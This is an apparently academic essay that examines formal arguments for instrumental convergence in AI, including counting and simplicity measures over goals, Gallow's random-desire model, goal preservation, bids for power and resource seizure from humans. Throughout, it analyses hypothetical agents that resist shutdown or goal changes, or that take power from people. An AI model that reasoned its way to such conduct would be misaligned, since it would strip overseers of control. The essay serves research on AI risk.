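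Independent values do fit some systems. Programmers have given chess programs random scores for the positions at the end of their search, and found that the programs still played better when they searched further ahead. A move that leaves more positions open gives the program more random scores to choose from, so the highest of them tends to be higher. The program therefore favours moves that give its pieces freedom, which is also good play in real chess. The counting argument predicts behaviour well here because the programmers assigned the scores independently.

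Thorstad gives another example of why adding outcomes to the list may mean little. He can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values would make robbery the better choice. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four outcomes, and 18 of them make a crime the best choice. Adding these outcomes raises the share of rearranged goals that favour crime from a half to three quarters, but it doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one.

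### States, outcomes and histories

Even with a fixed set of events, we have to decide what goals are about. Suppose that on the first day a machine either connects itself to a games console or permanently disconnects itself. On each of the next ten days, it presses one of two buttons. If it is connected, one button starts a game of chess and the other a game of Go. If it is disconnected, the buttons do nothing and the screen stays blank.

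The machine's goal might assign values to what is on the screen at the end, to the total number of days it spends on each game, or to the whole sequence of events. If the values in each case are drawn independently from the same distribution, the share of goals that favour connecting differs greatly between the three cases.

| What the goal assigns values to | Possibilities if connected | Possibilities if disconnected | Goals that favour connecting |
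|---|---|---|---|
| The screen on the last day | 2 | 1 | 66.7% |
| The number of days of each game | 11 | 1 | 91.7% |
| The sequence of screens | 1,024 | 1 | 99.9% |
| The sequence of screens and button presses | 1,024 | 1,024 | 50% |

The first figure also applies if the machine adds up a daily reward for each kind of screen, as in a Markov decision process without discounting. Its best plan is then to repeat whichever game has the higher reward, so all that matters is whether a blank screen has a higher reward still. Requiring goals to be sums of rewards for states removes nearly all of the 1,024 ways being connected could help.

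Turner modeled an agent that flips the pixels of an image, where flipping one particular pixel at the start takes away the agent's control over everything it sees later. Convergence was extremely strong for arbitrary utilities over sequences of observations, weaker for rewards on states, and absent when utilities could also depend on the agent's own actions.

It disappears because, in this last case, the disconnected machine has as many possible histories as the connected one. It can still press the buttons in 1,024 orders, and its goal may value those orders differently even though the order affects nothing else in the world. We can pair each history that follows connection with one that follows disconnection and swap the values a goal assigns to them. Every goal that favours connecting then has a partner that favours disconnecting, so the two groups are the same size. If disconnection had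 destroyed the machine, it would have pressed no buttons, and the figure would have been 99.9% again.

Goals of this kind can make any behaviour optimal. If we assign a utility of 1 to whatever sequence of presses the machine actually produces and 0 to every other sequence, the machine counts as a perfect maximiser of expected utility, even if its behaviour looks random. If we allow such goals and weight them equally, we can't infer anything about whether an agent will try to keep control over the world from the fact that it maximises expected utility.

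Richard Ngo, who has written on AI risk with Bales, raised a related objection in an online exchange with Turner. He thought the claim that most utility functions lead to strong convergent goals depended heavily on how one counts utility functions. Suppose that a noticeable share of an agent's actions are random. The agent may be a very simple program, but any simple utility function we attribute to it will sooner or later conflict with one of its random actions. The only utility function that fits everything the agent does may be extremely complicated, and it becomes more complicated the longer the agent runs.

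Turner agreed that sampling utility functions uniformly over whole histories of the universe might produce no convergence. He defended a narrower claim about reward functions, which have more structure. Rewards usually add up over time, so more is better, and they depend on what the agent observes. An agent that finds a way to earn reward can often reuse it in many situations, but only if it survives. These features do make survival useful, but they come from the form of the reward function, and Ngo questioned whether the goals that agents learn would have that form.

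Turner later connected this issue with the expected utility theorem that Omohundro relied on, which links coherent preferences to a utility function. He showed that relabelling the outcomes in a coherent preference ordering relabels them in its utility function in the same way, so the orbits of the two match member by member. If two thirds of the utility functions in an orbit favour connecting, so do two thirds of the corresponding preference orderings.

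He concluded that coherence can be evidence that an agent will want to survive and keep its options open, but only if its preferences are about the right sort of thing. Coherent preferences about what appears on the screen would be some evidence that the machine will connect itself, but coherent preferences about sequences that include its own button presses would not. Even in the first case, we can treat the share as a probability only if we have a reason to weight the members of the orbit equally. We therefore still have to choose a measure, over preferences instead of utility functions, and this is just as hard.

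This also affects Omohundro's example of the agent that drives in circles between three cities. If the agent's preferences are about journeys, it may like driving in circles, in which case it has wasted nothing. To rule this out, we need to assume that the agent cares only about where it ends up. That is often a reasonable assumption about the agent's goals, but it does not follow from coherence alone.

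### Weighting goals by simplicity

In his reply to Ngo, Turner suggested that convergence might return if simpler goals had more weight. The usual way to assign such weights is to fix a programming language and find the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes each goal. Each extra bit halves the goal's weight, so a goal whose shortest program is 20 bits long has 1,024 times the weight of one whose shortest program is 30 bits long. With a suitable encoding of programs, the weights of infinitely many goals add up to no more than 1, so a simplicity measure, unlike equal weights, can cover an infinite space of goals.

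Such a measure gives some reason to expect more convergence. A goal that assigns an unrelated number to each of the machine's histories needs a long program, because it has to contain all the numbers. A goal such as "play as much chess as possible" needs only a short one, and a machine with this goal has to connect itself. Many goals that people can state briefly involve changing something in the world, which usually requires some control over it.

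But the goal "press the left button every day" is also short, and the machine can achieve it just as well when it is disconnected. Turner argued that if goals can refer to actions, short programs can make many sequences of actions optimal. He expected a simplicity measure to change the exact figures in that case, but not the general conclusion that convergence is absent. So even with a simplicity measure, we still have to decide what goals can refer to.

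For rewards on states, Turner proved a limited result. Take any reward function that makes shutdown optimal, and suppose that swapping the values of certain states turns it into one that makes staying on optimal. We can compute the new function by running the old program and then making the swap. If the extra instructions take C bits, the new function has at least 2^−C times the weight of the old one. Adding up over all such functions gives

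P(staying on is optimal) ≥ 2^−C × P(shutdown is optimal)

where each side counts only goals with a strict preference. If C is 15, the goals that favour staying on have at least 1/32,768 of the weight of those that favour shutdown. If C is 100, the guaranteed fraction is less than one part in 10^30.

C depends on the environment, because a program that searches for the right swap needs a description of the environment to search in. Turner first thought C was the same for every environment, and corrected the claim after a reader pointed this out. A realistic environment takes many bits to describe, so the guarantee may be almost useless in the cases that matter most. Turner expected the true probability to be far above the guaranteed minimum, since there are many possible swaps and other ways to write a program for a goal that favours power. This seems plausible, but nobody in these discussions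 proved it.

Having many swaps helps the argument less under simplicity weights than under equal weights. With equal weights, 1,024 ways to turn a goal that favours disconnecting into one that favours connecting give a ratio of at least 1,024 to 1. With simplicity weights, the program for each new goal has to specify which of the 1,024 swaps to make. That takes about ten bits if no swap is easier to describe than the others, so each new goal has about 1/1,024 of the original goal's weight. The program's other instructions reduce that weight further. Together, the new goals therefore have about the same weight as the original goal, less that reduction, and the argument can establish rough parity at best.

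The same reasoning works in the opposite direction. Swapping the value of shutdown with that of the highest-valued outcome turns any goal that favours staying on into one that favours shutdown. Once a program has a description of the environment, a short set of instructions can make this swap. Goals that favour shutdown therefore have a guaranteed minimum share too, and we cannot tell from the two guarantees which kind of goal is more probable.

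Finally, the weights depend on the language. Suppose one language needs three bits to express the goal of being off and ten bits to express the goal of playing chess. The first goal then has 128 times the weight of the second. Another language might reverse these lengths, and so reverse the ratio. For any two general-purpose programming languages, there is a fixed limit to how much longer a program has to be in one than in the other, because each language can contain a translator for the other. When we use simplicity to choose between theories, enough data will eventually outweigh this difference. But when we try to predict a machine's goal before seeing what it does, we have no such data, and a translator of only 100 bits allows the weights to differ by a factor of more than 10^30.

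Ngo and another participant in the discussion both accepted that a goal can be complicated in one vocabulary and simple in another. Their example was Ngo's randomly acting agent. The other participant suggested adding a note to our description of the world whenever the agent acts at random. The agent's behaviour would then maximise a short utility function that counts the notes. Ngo replied that we would need notes for every way an agent might think, and that by then it would be better to study the ways of thinking directly.

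### What would justify a measure

Proving a result for every measure in a stated family avoids relying on a single doubtful one. Tarsney does this for the distributions that meet his conditions of ignorance, and his result about interiority needs no measure at all. But the family has to include the distributions we have reason to take seriously. Tarsney's symmetry condition allows the utilities of different outcomes to be correlated only if every pair is equally correlated, so it excludes a distribution in which the utilities of the dream states are more correlated with one another than with those of chess or Go.

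We could use a family that includes such cases and report a range. If the nine dream states can share values in any grouping while the three ordinary outcomes have independent values, between 25% and 75% of goals favour Dreamland. If the ordinary outcomes can share values as well, the range is 25% to 90%. So at least a tenth of goals favour the ordinary outcomes under every grouping. This claim is much weaker than Bostrom's "almost any", but it does not depend on a count of states that a modeller could change at will. A tenth may also be enough to matter if those goals are dangerous.

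A different kind of robustness could come from how the world works. The researcher John Wentworth gives the example of a strategy game in which players can create, move and destroy many units and buildings. In the long run, most of the details stop mattering, and what a player can do depends mainly on the quantities of a few resources. Anyone who wants to control events far away or much later will therefore compete for those resources, whatever events they have in mind. If real environments are like this, we could see what goals about distant events have in common without weighting them all. We would still need to know how likely a machine is to have such a goal, and whether the benefits of pursuing it outweigh what the machine would give up to get the resources.

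The other justification for a measure is evidence about where an agent's goals come from. We accept 1/6 for each face of a die largely because of what we know about how people make and throw dice, and we would change the numbers if we learned that one face was weighted. For machines, the corresponding evidence would have to come from their training. It could show which outcomes a machine distinguishes, which ones it values equally, and whether it cares about its own actions, all of which a modeller otherwise has to assume.

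## From what is useful to what an agent will choose

To predict an agent's behavior from a measure over goals, we also need to know which choice each goal makes rational, given what the agent could gain and what it would risk or give up. Gallow studies this step in *Instrumental Divergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024). He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires nobody has designed, and grants for the sake of argument that these desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He then works out which choices would be likely if Sia were perfectly rational about means.

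### Random desires

Gallow represents Sia's desires as a utility function, D, over worlds, where a world is a complete way things might turn out. A world includes all of history, so Sia can care about what happens after her destruction, or want never to have existed. She values an act at its expected utility, the sum of D(W) × P(W) over all worlds W, where P(W) is the probability of W if she performs the act.

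Her desires count as random if our probabilities for them meet three conditions. First, the value she assigns to a world has the same expectation, μ, for every world. Second, for each world, that value is as likely to exceed μ by any given amount as to fall short by that amount. Third, learning the values of some worlds doesn't change our probabilities for the values of others. This last assumption is doubtful when worlds resemble each other.

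Tarsney requires symmetry between outcomes, while the second condition here requires symmetry between liking and disliking. Agents that are happy with most outcomes and hate a few could satisfy Tarsney's conditions but not the ones here.

How much detail the worlds contain also matters. In what Gallow calls a small-world decision, two different acts could lead to the same world, so the description of that world leaves out which act Sia chose. In a grand-world decision, every world includes the choice that led to it, and Sia may care about that choice. Gallow thinks we should use grand worlds to assess the risk from AI. If Sia most wants to calculate the digits of pi, for example, we shouldn't rule out in advance that she would rather keep calculating than pause to turn humanity's atoms into something else.

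He shows the difference with a decision in which Sia can either bring about any world she chooses for certain or take a gamble that might lead to any of them. In the small-world version, no desires make the gamble better than every alternative, because one of the certain acts gives her a favourite world. In the grand-world version, she might like not knowing what will happen, which could make the gamble best. More generally, for every act in a grand-world decision, infinitely many possible desires make that act better than all the others.

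### Two acts, and more than two

Under the three conditions, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer act A to act B as to prefer B to A. This is because flipping her desires around μ, so that a world 3 points above μ moves to 3 points below it, reverses her preference between the two acts, and the flipped desires are as probable as the originals. The result holds in both small and grand worlds. It agrees with the earlier finding that if the owner picks the game at random, staying on is optimal for exactly half of all reward functions.

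The pairwise result needs only that each complete set of desires is as likely as its upside-down version. This can be true even if similar worlds always have similar values, so the result doesn't depend on the assumption that similar worlds have unrelated values. Several readers objected to that assumption in Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023), a draft he posted online for comment.

With three or more acts, the result no longer implies that each is equally likely to be the best. For this case Gallow assumes that the value of each world has a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same mean and the same standard deviation, σ. The expected utility of an act then has a standard deviation of σ multiplied by

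‖P‖ = √(sum of P(W)² over all worlds W)

An act with one certain result has ‖P‖ = 1. With two equally likely results, ‖P‖ is about 0.71, and with a hundred it is 0.1. A gamble over many worlds averages many unrelated values, so its expected utility stays close to μ and is rarely the highest. In a grand-world decision, Sia is therefore more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In an illustration with three acts, the probabilities of choosing each are 38%, 33% and 29%.

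The effect can be larger when one act has a guaranteed result and two others are gambles over a huge number of worlds. The act with the guaranteed result is then best about half the time, and each gamble about a quarter. But that act is also the worst of the three about half the time, because its value varies more than the gambles' values do.

Gallow sees no reason to think that Bostrom's convergent values generally leave less to chance. An agent that improves its own mind cannot easily predict its later choices, and the survival of a novel and disruptive agent may make the future less predictable. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People who pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

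His last result for single decisions is that, in a grand-world decision with n acts, Sia chooses any given act with probability at least 1/2^(n−1). To be best, an act must beat the n − 1 other acts. It beats each with probability 1/2, and beating some of them never makes it less likely to beat the rest. The minimum is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

The minimum depends on how many acts the modeller distinguishes. If one of three acts would be a catastrophe, the minimum for that act is 25%. If we describe the two harmless acts in more detail and count them as nine, it falls to about 0.2%. The number of outcomes in the earlier theorems also depends on the modeller.

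### Plans with several steps

Power is useful mainly for later choices, so looking at single decisions misses much of what matters. When an agent faces a series of choices, a plan specifies what it will do at each one. Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should use plans. A resolute agent finds the plan that looks best at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated agent first predicts what its later self would choose, then picks the best first step given that prediction.

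Gallow illustrates the difference with a puzzle. Sia wants only paperclips. Yesterday, people who can predict her perfectly gave her 100 paperclips if they expected her to give one back tomorrow, and none otherwise. Today she can give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing their prediction. She judges each act by how glad she would be to learn that she had done it. If she hears the prediction, she will see no point in giving one back tomorrow, so they will have predicted this and given her nothing. If she doesn't hear it, she will give one back, because doing so would be a sign that she has the 100. A sophisticated Sia therefore gives up 90 today and one tomorrow, and ends up with 9. A resolute Sia keeps the 90, gives one back as planned even after hearing the prediction, and ends up with 99. An agent that could bind its later self to a plan would behave like a resolute one.

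In ordinary cases, this puzzle seems to have little to do with instrumental convergence. If an agent's desires stay the same and nobody rewards it for what they expect it to do, the best plan is one that its later self will be willing to carry out, so the two kinds of agent choose the same actions.

Both kinds tend to choose acts that allow more choices later. Suppose there are ten prizes, and each day Sia can take that day's prize and end the game or wait for the next one. Nine of the ten possible plans begin with waiting. If the values of the prizes are independent draws from the same distribution, each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, so she waits on the first day with probability 90%. This is the same k/(k + 1) given by counting reward functions, with k = 9.

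Readers asked whether this result implies a tendency towards survival and resources. Gallow answered that an act which allows more choices need not guarantee that the agent will get to make them. In his example, Sia chooses between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives the round, she faces the same choice again. Most plans begin with a round of roulette, and he concluded that a resolute Sia with normally distributed desires is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. A sophisticated Sia is less inclined to play, but still favours it.

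The example works because Sia's desires are about whole worlds, and "dead after round two" gets a random value just as "alive after round two" does, so she is as likely to be pleased by death as by anything else. Most goals that people have in mind when they discuss AI are different, because a dead agent can do nothing more to achieve them. Roulette shows that a preference for choices is not the same as a preference for survival, but an agent with unfinished work would have a good reason to avoid the game.

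### Keeping one's desires

Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. In his example, Sia will choose between two prizes, a and b. Before that, she can change her desires, and she knows her new desires would make her choose a. If she cares only about which prize she gets, either she prefers b and should keep her current desires, or she prefers a and is indifferent between keeping and changing them.

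If Sia may also care about having changed her desires, there are three worlds to compare: she changes her desires and gets a, keeps them and gets a, or keeps them and gets b. If the values of these worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, each world is equally likely to have the highest value, so she keeps her desires with probability two thirds. Keeping them is more likely because it lets her choose whichever prize she now wants, while changing them means she gets a.

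Gallow explained to a reader that this is a tendency not to want one's desires changed, which is different from wanting to continue having them. An agent that dies has not changed its desires, so the result does not imply self-preservation.

The result also doesn't extend to every decision about changing goals because, as Bostrom recognised, other agents may respond to what an agent wants. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of an agent that changes its goals so that it will always honour contracts. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a paperclip maximiser in the hands of a more powerful AI, which orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the order came with the right threat or reward, obeying could produce the most paperclips.

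### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler go further and deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

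One of their examples, which a critic simplified online, is about Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal on the second day unless she presses a button on the first. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and stops on the second, when she no longer has a goal that requires her to paint. If they are right, she is never irrational about means.

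The critic replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one without pressing it. Southan, Ward and Semler anticipate this objection. They answer that when the missing means is the goal itself, the agent never fails at a goal it still has. But as the critic pointed out, people can plan well and fail through bad luck. People are irrational about means when they neglect something they know their goal requires, whether or not they fail, and Marian does this on the first day. I find the critic's reply convincing.

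Others suspected that the argument works only for short-sighted agents. Suppose a machine that wants paperclips can either make ten a day for two days, or make ten today, switch overnight to wanting cakes, and bake ten cakes tomorrow. By its present goal, keeping the goal is worth 20 and switching is worth 10. If we instead score each day by the goal the machine has that day, both options are worth 20. One commenter noted that an agent using this second method would do even better by switching to an extremely easy goal. We would expect it to do so at once if it could.

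Expected-utility theory, as people usually apply it to AI, uses the first method, and so does Gallow's result about desires. The timing problem therefore doesn't refute that result, but it raises the question of whether rationality about means requires the first method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), someone is instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. This leaves open how she should treat ends she is about to lose. Southan says the argument assumes neither short-sightedness nor the second method.

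Southan agrees that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it and that keeping it can be rational. Southan also does not predict that AI systems will abandon their goals. A commenter argued that we will probably build systems that protect their goals, because humans roughly do this and current AI systems seem to as well. Southan found this plausible but noted that it relies on assumptions about what a superintelligence will be like, which the convergence thesis was supposed to avoid.

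### One plan against all the others

Tarsney's proof that random agents favour power is compatible with the pairwise result that any two acts are equally likely to be preferred. Tarsney compares positions, valuing each by the best lottery available from it, whereas the pairwise result is about comparing one complete plan with another.

A reader of the draft made this point by imagining an agent that can make small edits to the world over a million time steps. The agent can also start by improving its technology to make its later edits larger. The reader argued that almost all the best plans might start this way, even though any two particular plans are equally likely to be preferred. Gallow was not at all confident about what random desires would favour in this case, given his trade-off between having more plans and leaving more to chance. The reader then suggested removing both effects by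 making the environment predictable and giving the agent the same number of choices whether or not it improved its technology.

In a much smaller case of this kind, a counter starts at zero and an agent has eleven days. Each day the agent can move the counter one step up or down, or leave it alone. On the first day only, it can instead improve its technology, after which every move is ten steps long. Without the improvement, the counter can end on any whole number from −11 to 11. With it, the counter can end on any multiple of ten from −100 to 100.

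Half of all agents want the counter to end as near as possible to some number, and the other half want it to end as far as possible from some number. That number is equally likely to be any whole number from −100 to 100. Every goal then has an equally likely opposite, so an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. But agents that want the counter to end far from their number should always improve their technology first, because only then can they reach 100 or −100. Improving technology is also the best first step for 170 of the 201 possible goals of ending near a number, those where the number is more than 15 steps from zero. In total, it is the best first step for 92% of agents.

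The figure depends on the assumption that nearby numbers have similar values.

| What the agent assigns values to | Share of agents for which improving technology is strictly best |
|---|---|
| Nearness to a number, or distance from it | 92% |
| Each final number, with unrelated values | 44% |
| Each complete sequence of actions, with unrelated values | 25% |

In the second case, the counter can end on 41 different numbers, 18 of which it can reach only with the improvement. In the third case, each of the four possible first actions begins the same number of sequences, so improving technology is no more likely than any other. The reader proposed applying Gallow's standard for convergence, a probability above 1/n, to first actions instead of whole plans. By this standard, improving technology is convergent in the first two cases but not in the third, the one that matches Gallow's grand worlds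 and independent values.

Grand worlds also change Tarsney's results. When the chess machine can turn itself off later and cares only about the outcome, two thirds of goals strictly favour staying on and the rest are indifferent, ignoring ties. If "off now" and "off later" have separate random values, there are four worlds, and staying on can lead to three of them. Staying on is then strictly better for 75% of goals, and shutting down at once for the other 25%.

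So more agents than before prefer the powerful position, but some now prefer the other one. When outcomes include the act that led to them, two positions never share an outcome, so neither can contain the other's options. Only those of Tarsney's relations that let us relabel outcomes can still apply. Whether we should include acts in outcomes depends on whether AI systems will care about their own acts as well as the results.

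### What a bid for power costs

Neither approach shows how often an agent would take a serious risk for power. In the pairwise result, the chance of success makes no difference, because success leads to a world that Sia is as likely to dislike as to like. The result misses the supposed attraction of power, which is that an agent with enough of it can choose the world it likes best.

A simple model puts this back in. An agent can make a bid for power that succeeds with probability p. If the bid succeeds, the agent gets its favourite of a great many outcomes, with a utility of about 1. If it fails, other people or machines stop the agent and leave it with something close to its worst outcome, with a utility of about 0. If the agent makes no bid, it keeps the status quo, with a utility of s. The bid's expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the agent makes it whenever s is less than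 p.

The share of agents that bid is therefore the share for which s is below p. If s is uniform between 0 and 1, this share is p. If s is instead distributed like the highest of five uniform random numbers, the probability that s is below x is x⁵, so the share that bid is p⁵. This distribution describes agents that think most outcomes are nearly as good as their favourite. For discontented agents, we can use the lowest of five such numbers, which gives a share of 1 − (1 − p)⁵.

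| Chance of success | Uniform | Mostly contented agents | Mostly discontented agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.001% | 41% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | more than 99.9% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | more than 99.9% |

If we draw the utility of every outcome independently from any one of these distributions, the result is symmetric and regular in Tarsney's sense. His conditions of ignorance are therefore compatible with either 3% or 97% of agents gambling on an even chance of power. Gallow's conditions would exclude the second and third distributions because they are lopsided. If the distribution of s is symmetric around 1/2, exactly 50% of agents gamble when p is 50%. This result comes from assuming that agents are as likely to be contented as discontented, and ignorance about their goals is a weak reason to assume so.

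The consequences of failure matter just as much. If a failed bid returned the agent to the status quo, every agent with s below 1 would bid, however small its chances. If failure instead left the agent with a payoff of 0, and the attempt lowered its payoff by 0.1 whether or not it succeeded, the agent would bid only when s was below p − 0.1. With a 90% chance of success, that reduction would lower the share of contented agents that bid from 59% to 33%.

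These figures partly support the view that instrumental convergence becomes stronger as agents become more capable. Even contented agents nearly all bid when success is almost certain and they lose nothing by trying. An agent that declines today may also be waiting for better odds, so good behaviour while p is low is weak evidence of what it would do if p rose. However, p also depends on how well people have protected themselves, and s depends on how well the status quo suits the agent.

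### Several goals, modest goals and scruples

Verbal arguments for convergence usually take one goal at a time. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that they tend to treat an intelligent agent as an optimiser with a single overriding goal, whereas agents with several goals have to make trade-offs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a related logical point about self-preservation. Even if staying on helps with one of an agent's final goals, it may not help with the whole set.

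For example, a machine might have two goals, winning at chess, with weight w, and following its owner's instructions, with weight 1 − w. Breaking into other computers would raise its chess score from 0.5 to 0.9 but lower its obedience score from 1 to 0.2. The added power is useful for its chess goal whatever w is, but the machine should break in only if the gain of 0.4w exceeds the loss of 0.8(1 − w), which requires w to be more than two thirds.

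This is a good objection to reasoning about one goal at a time, but the theorems still apply to agents with several goals. A utility function can combine any number of goals, and Tarsney's random agents may have many. Having several goals can also make resources more attractive. If a machine has to divide its computing time between chess and mathematics, extra computers would help with both.

Modest goals reduce the appeal of power in a different way. An agent that wants only to deliver some milk, and is 99% likely to succeed by ordinary means, has an s of 0.99. In the model, it would bid for power only if the bid were more than 99% likely to succeed, and a bid that delayed the milk would be even less attractive. The agent that keeps counting its 32 paperclips differs because Bostrom assumes it can get the extra resources without giving up anything it cares about. Modest goals are therefore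 safest when seeking power is risky or slow.

Some agents might not maximise expected utility. A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough, say one with an expected utility of at least 0.8. If the status quo is worth 0.85 and a bid for power is worth 0.9, a maximiser would make the bid, but a satisficer might do either, because its rule neither requires extreme means nor forbids them. If it considers the status quo first, it will leave things as they are. If it picks at random from ten acceptable options and only one is a bid for power, the probability of a bid is 10%.

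An agent could also dislike seeking power regardless of the outcome. We can represent a limited aversion by subtracting 0.3 from the value of a bid. With p at 50%, the agent then bids only if s is below 0.2. Among contented agents, this lowers the share that bid from 3% to 0.03%. An agent with an absolute rule against such bids would never make one, even if it were certain to succeed.

Tarsney suggested that if we know nothing about an agent, we should think it as likely to be attracted to power-seeking as averse to it. The two possibilities do not always cancel out. If half of the contented agents have the aversion and the other half get a bonus of 0.3 for bidding, the share that would bid rises to 33% in the second half and from 3% to 16% overall. Randomly assigned attitudes to power would therefore make these agents more dangerous on average, while an aversion that developers had reliably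 trained into them would make them much safer.

### Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

Most of these calculations assume agents that maximise expected utility. Omohundro expected advanced systems to do so because others could exploit them otherwise. Elliott Thornley's *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) and Adam Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2025) dispute this kind of argument. The expected utility theorem shows that an agent can be represented as a maximiser if its preferences satisfy certain axioms. A separate argument is needed to show that an agent that violates an axiom will lose out, and that capable agents will therefore satisfy them all.

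One axiom, completeness, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose a machine prefers 61 minutes of chess to 60, but has no preference between an hour of Go and either length of chess. Its preferences are incomplete, because if it were indifferent between an hour of chess and an hour of Go, it would prefer the longer game of chess to Go. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give Go the same number as both games of chess while giving the longer game a higher number than the shorter one.

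The machine can avoid exploitation by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already given up. Without this rule, it could swap 61 minutes of chess for an hour of Go, then swap the Go for 60 minutes of chess, and end up worse off. The rule would make it refuse the second swap. It can follow the rule without filling the gap in its preferences, so avoiding exploitation doesn't force it to become an expected-utility maximiser.

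The threat of exploitation may also be weak in practice. An agent that seldom meets anyone offering such trades loses little by being vulnerable to them. Bostrom made a similar point about agents that never bet. A defender of the assumption could reply that developers select systems that get results, which should remove many inconsistencies that hurt performance. This is plausible for the kinds of tasks developers test, but it gives less reason to expect complete preferences over every possible outcome.

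Agents may still be drawn to power without the assumption. A very cautious agent might treat a probability of success p as p², which expected-utility theory does not allow. If s is uniform, 25% of such agents would still bid with a 50% chance of success, and 81% would bid with a 90% chance. Gaps in preferences could matter more. A machine that had no preference between being on and being off, and still had none if either became slightly better, would have no reason to give anything up or take risks to prevent its shutdown, however well it played chess while it was on.

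## From gaining power to disempowering humanity

An agent can gain power without harming anyone. For example, a machine that learns Portuguese gains options without reducing anyone else's. The argument for catastrophic risk holds only if agents take so much power from people that people never get it back.

### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) was one of the earliest attempts to prove something of this kind. Its model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region, which changes that region's state. Some actions use up resources and others produce them, and the agent keeps whatever is left for later steps. Resources can include technology as well as energy and matter. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region and follows a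 plan that maximizes the total.

Suppose a machine's utility depends on the state of a chess hall but not on the state of the valley next door, where people live. It already has a plan for the hall that leaves the valley alone. It could also cover the valley with solar panels, which would return everything it put into them and produce extra energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a scheme like this a "cheap lunch". If the panels use only resources that the hall doesn't need, adding them is at least as good as leaving them out, because the plan for the hall still works and changes to the valley don't affect the machine's utility. If the extra energy would also let the machine improve the hall, every optimal plan takes resources from the valley.

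The machine may take the valley's resources even if it cares about the valley. Suppose the difference between the valley's best and worst states is worth only 5 units of utility to the machine. If using the valley's resources for the hall would add more than 5 units of utility, every optimal plan still takes resources from the valley.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits, each of which is 1, 0 or X. The agent gains a unit of energy when it turns a 1 into an X, and spends a unit when it turns a 0 into a 1. It tries to maximize the number of 1s, weighted by region. Suppose two regions, the hall and the valley, each start with four 1s and four 0s, and the hall has a weight of 1. If the valley has a weight of 0 or 0.5, the agent turns the valley's 1s into Xs and uses the energy to fill the hall with 1s. If the valley has a weight of 2, it does the reverse.

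Even in this last case, the people in the valley may be unhappy with the result. If they want their bits to read 10101010, the machine will set them to 11111111 because it values 1s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the machine will not leave people alone, no matter how much weight it gives to their region.

These results depend on the machine having a use for more resources. If the hall had only two 0s to fill, a machine that gave the valley a weight of 0.5 would burn two of the valley's 1s and leave the other two. The model also makes it hard for people to fight back, because regions affect one another only through the machine's resources. People can make the valley take more resources to exploit, but they can't enter the hall and destroy the chessboards.

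In the model, the agent trades as long as trade brings it more than force would. Suppose trade with the valley brings in 4 units of energy, and conquest would bring in 10 but use 7. The machine will trade. If better weapons reduce the energy conquest uses to 5, it will stop trading and invade. This is a reasonable answer to people who expect the benefits of cooperation to make powerful AI systems behave ethically, since those benefits may not last once one side is much stronger.

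Both researchers belonged to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New paper* (2015) announced the work as a study of strategies that tend to be useful for "most possible ends". But the theorems contain no measure over ends. They apply to every utility function that meets their conditions, and don't establish how many functions do.

We can define a measure over goals in the universe of bits by giving each region an independent random weight between 0 and 1. Suppose there are ten regions, each with two 1s and eight 0s. The machine does best by burning the 1s in the eight regions with the lowest weights, which gives it just enough energy to fill the other two. The valley is equally likely to have any rank, so the machine strips it with probability 80%. If each region started with eight 1s and two 0s, the probability would be only 20%. So even with the same measure over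 goals, the share of agents that strip the valley depends on how scarce resources are.

### Thorstad's objections to the model

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) describes the results as plausible but unsurprising. Thorstad argues that we already knew an agent would treat people badly if it cared as little for their welfare as he does for that of the coffee beans he grinds every morning. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's arguments obvious.

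The theorem about agents that do care is more interesting, but Thorstad thinks it changes the subject from the goals agents pursue to the trade-offs they make. Trade-offs are common and often justified, as when governments move resources from one region to another. The worrying claim is that a superintelligent agent would probably make one that permanently disempowered humanity. Philosophers have long discussed extreme trade-offs, such as giving everything to a "utility monster" that enjoys resources far more than anyone else. They have proposed many ways to avoid them, including absolute limits on harming others, extra weight for the worst off, and upper bounds on utility.

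An agent clever enough to overpower humanity could presumably understand these proposals, so Thorstad asks why we should model it as a simple counter of 1s, and calls this the "wise fool problem". This is a fair criticism of the universe of bits as a model of a real mind, but it doesn't show that a real mind would be safer. A machine could understand every argument against robbing the valley and still care only about the hall. Thorstad accepts that someone might argue for this possibility, but objects that the theorems assume it without argument.

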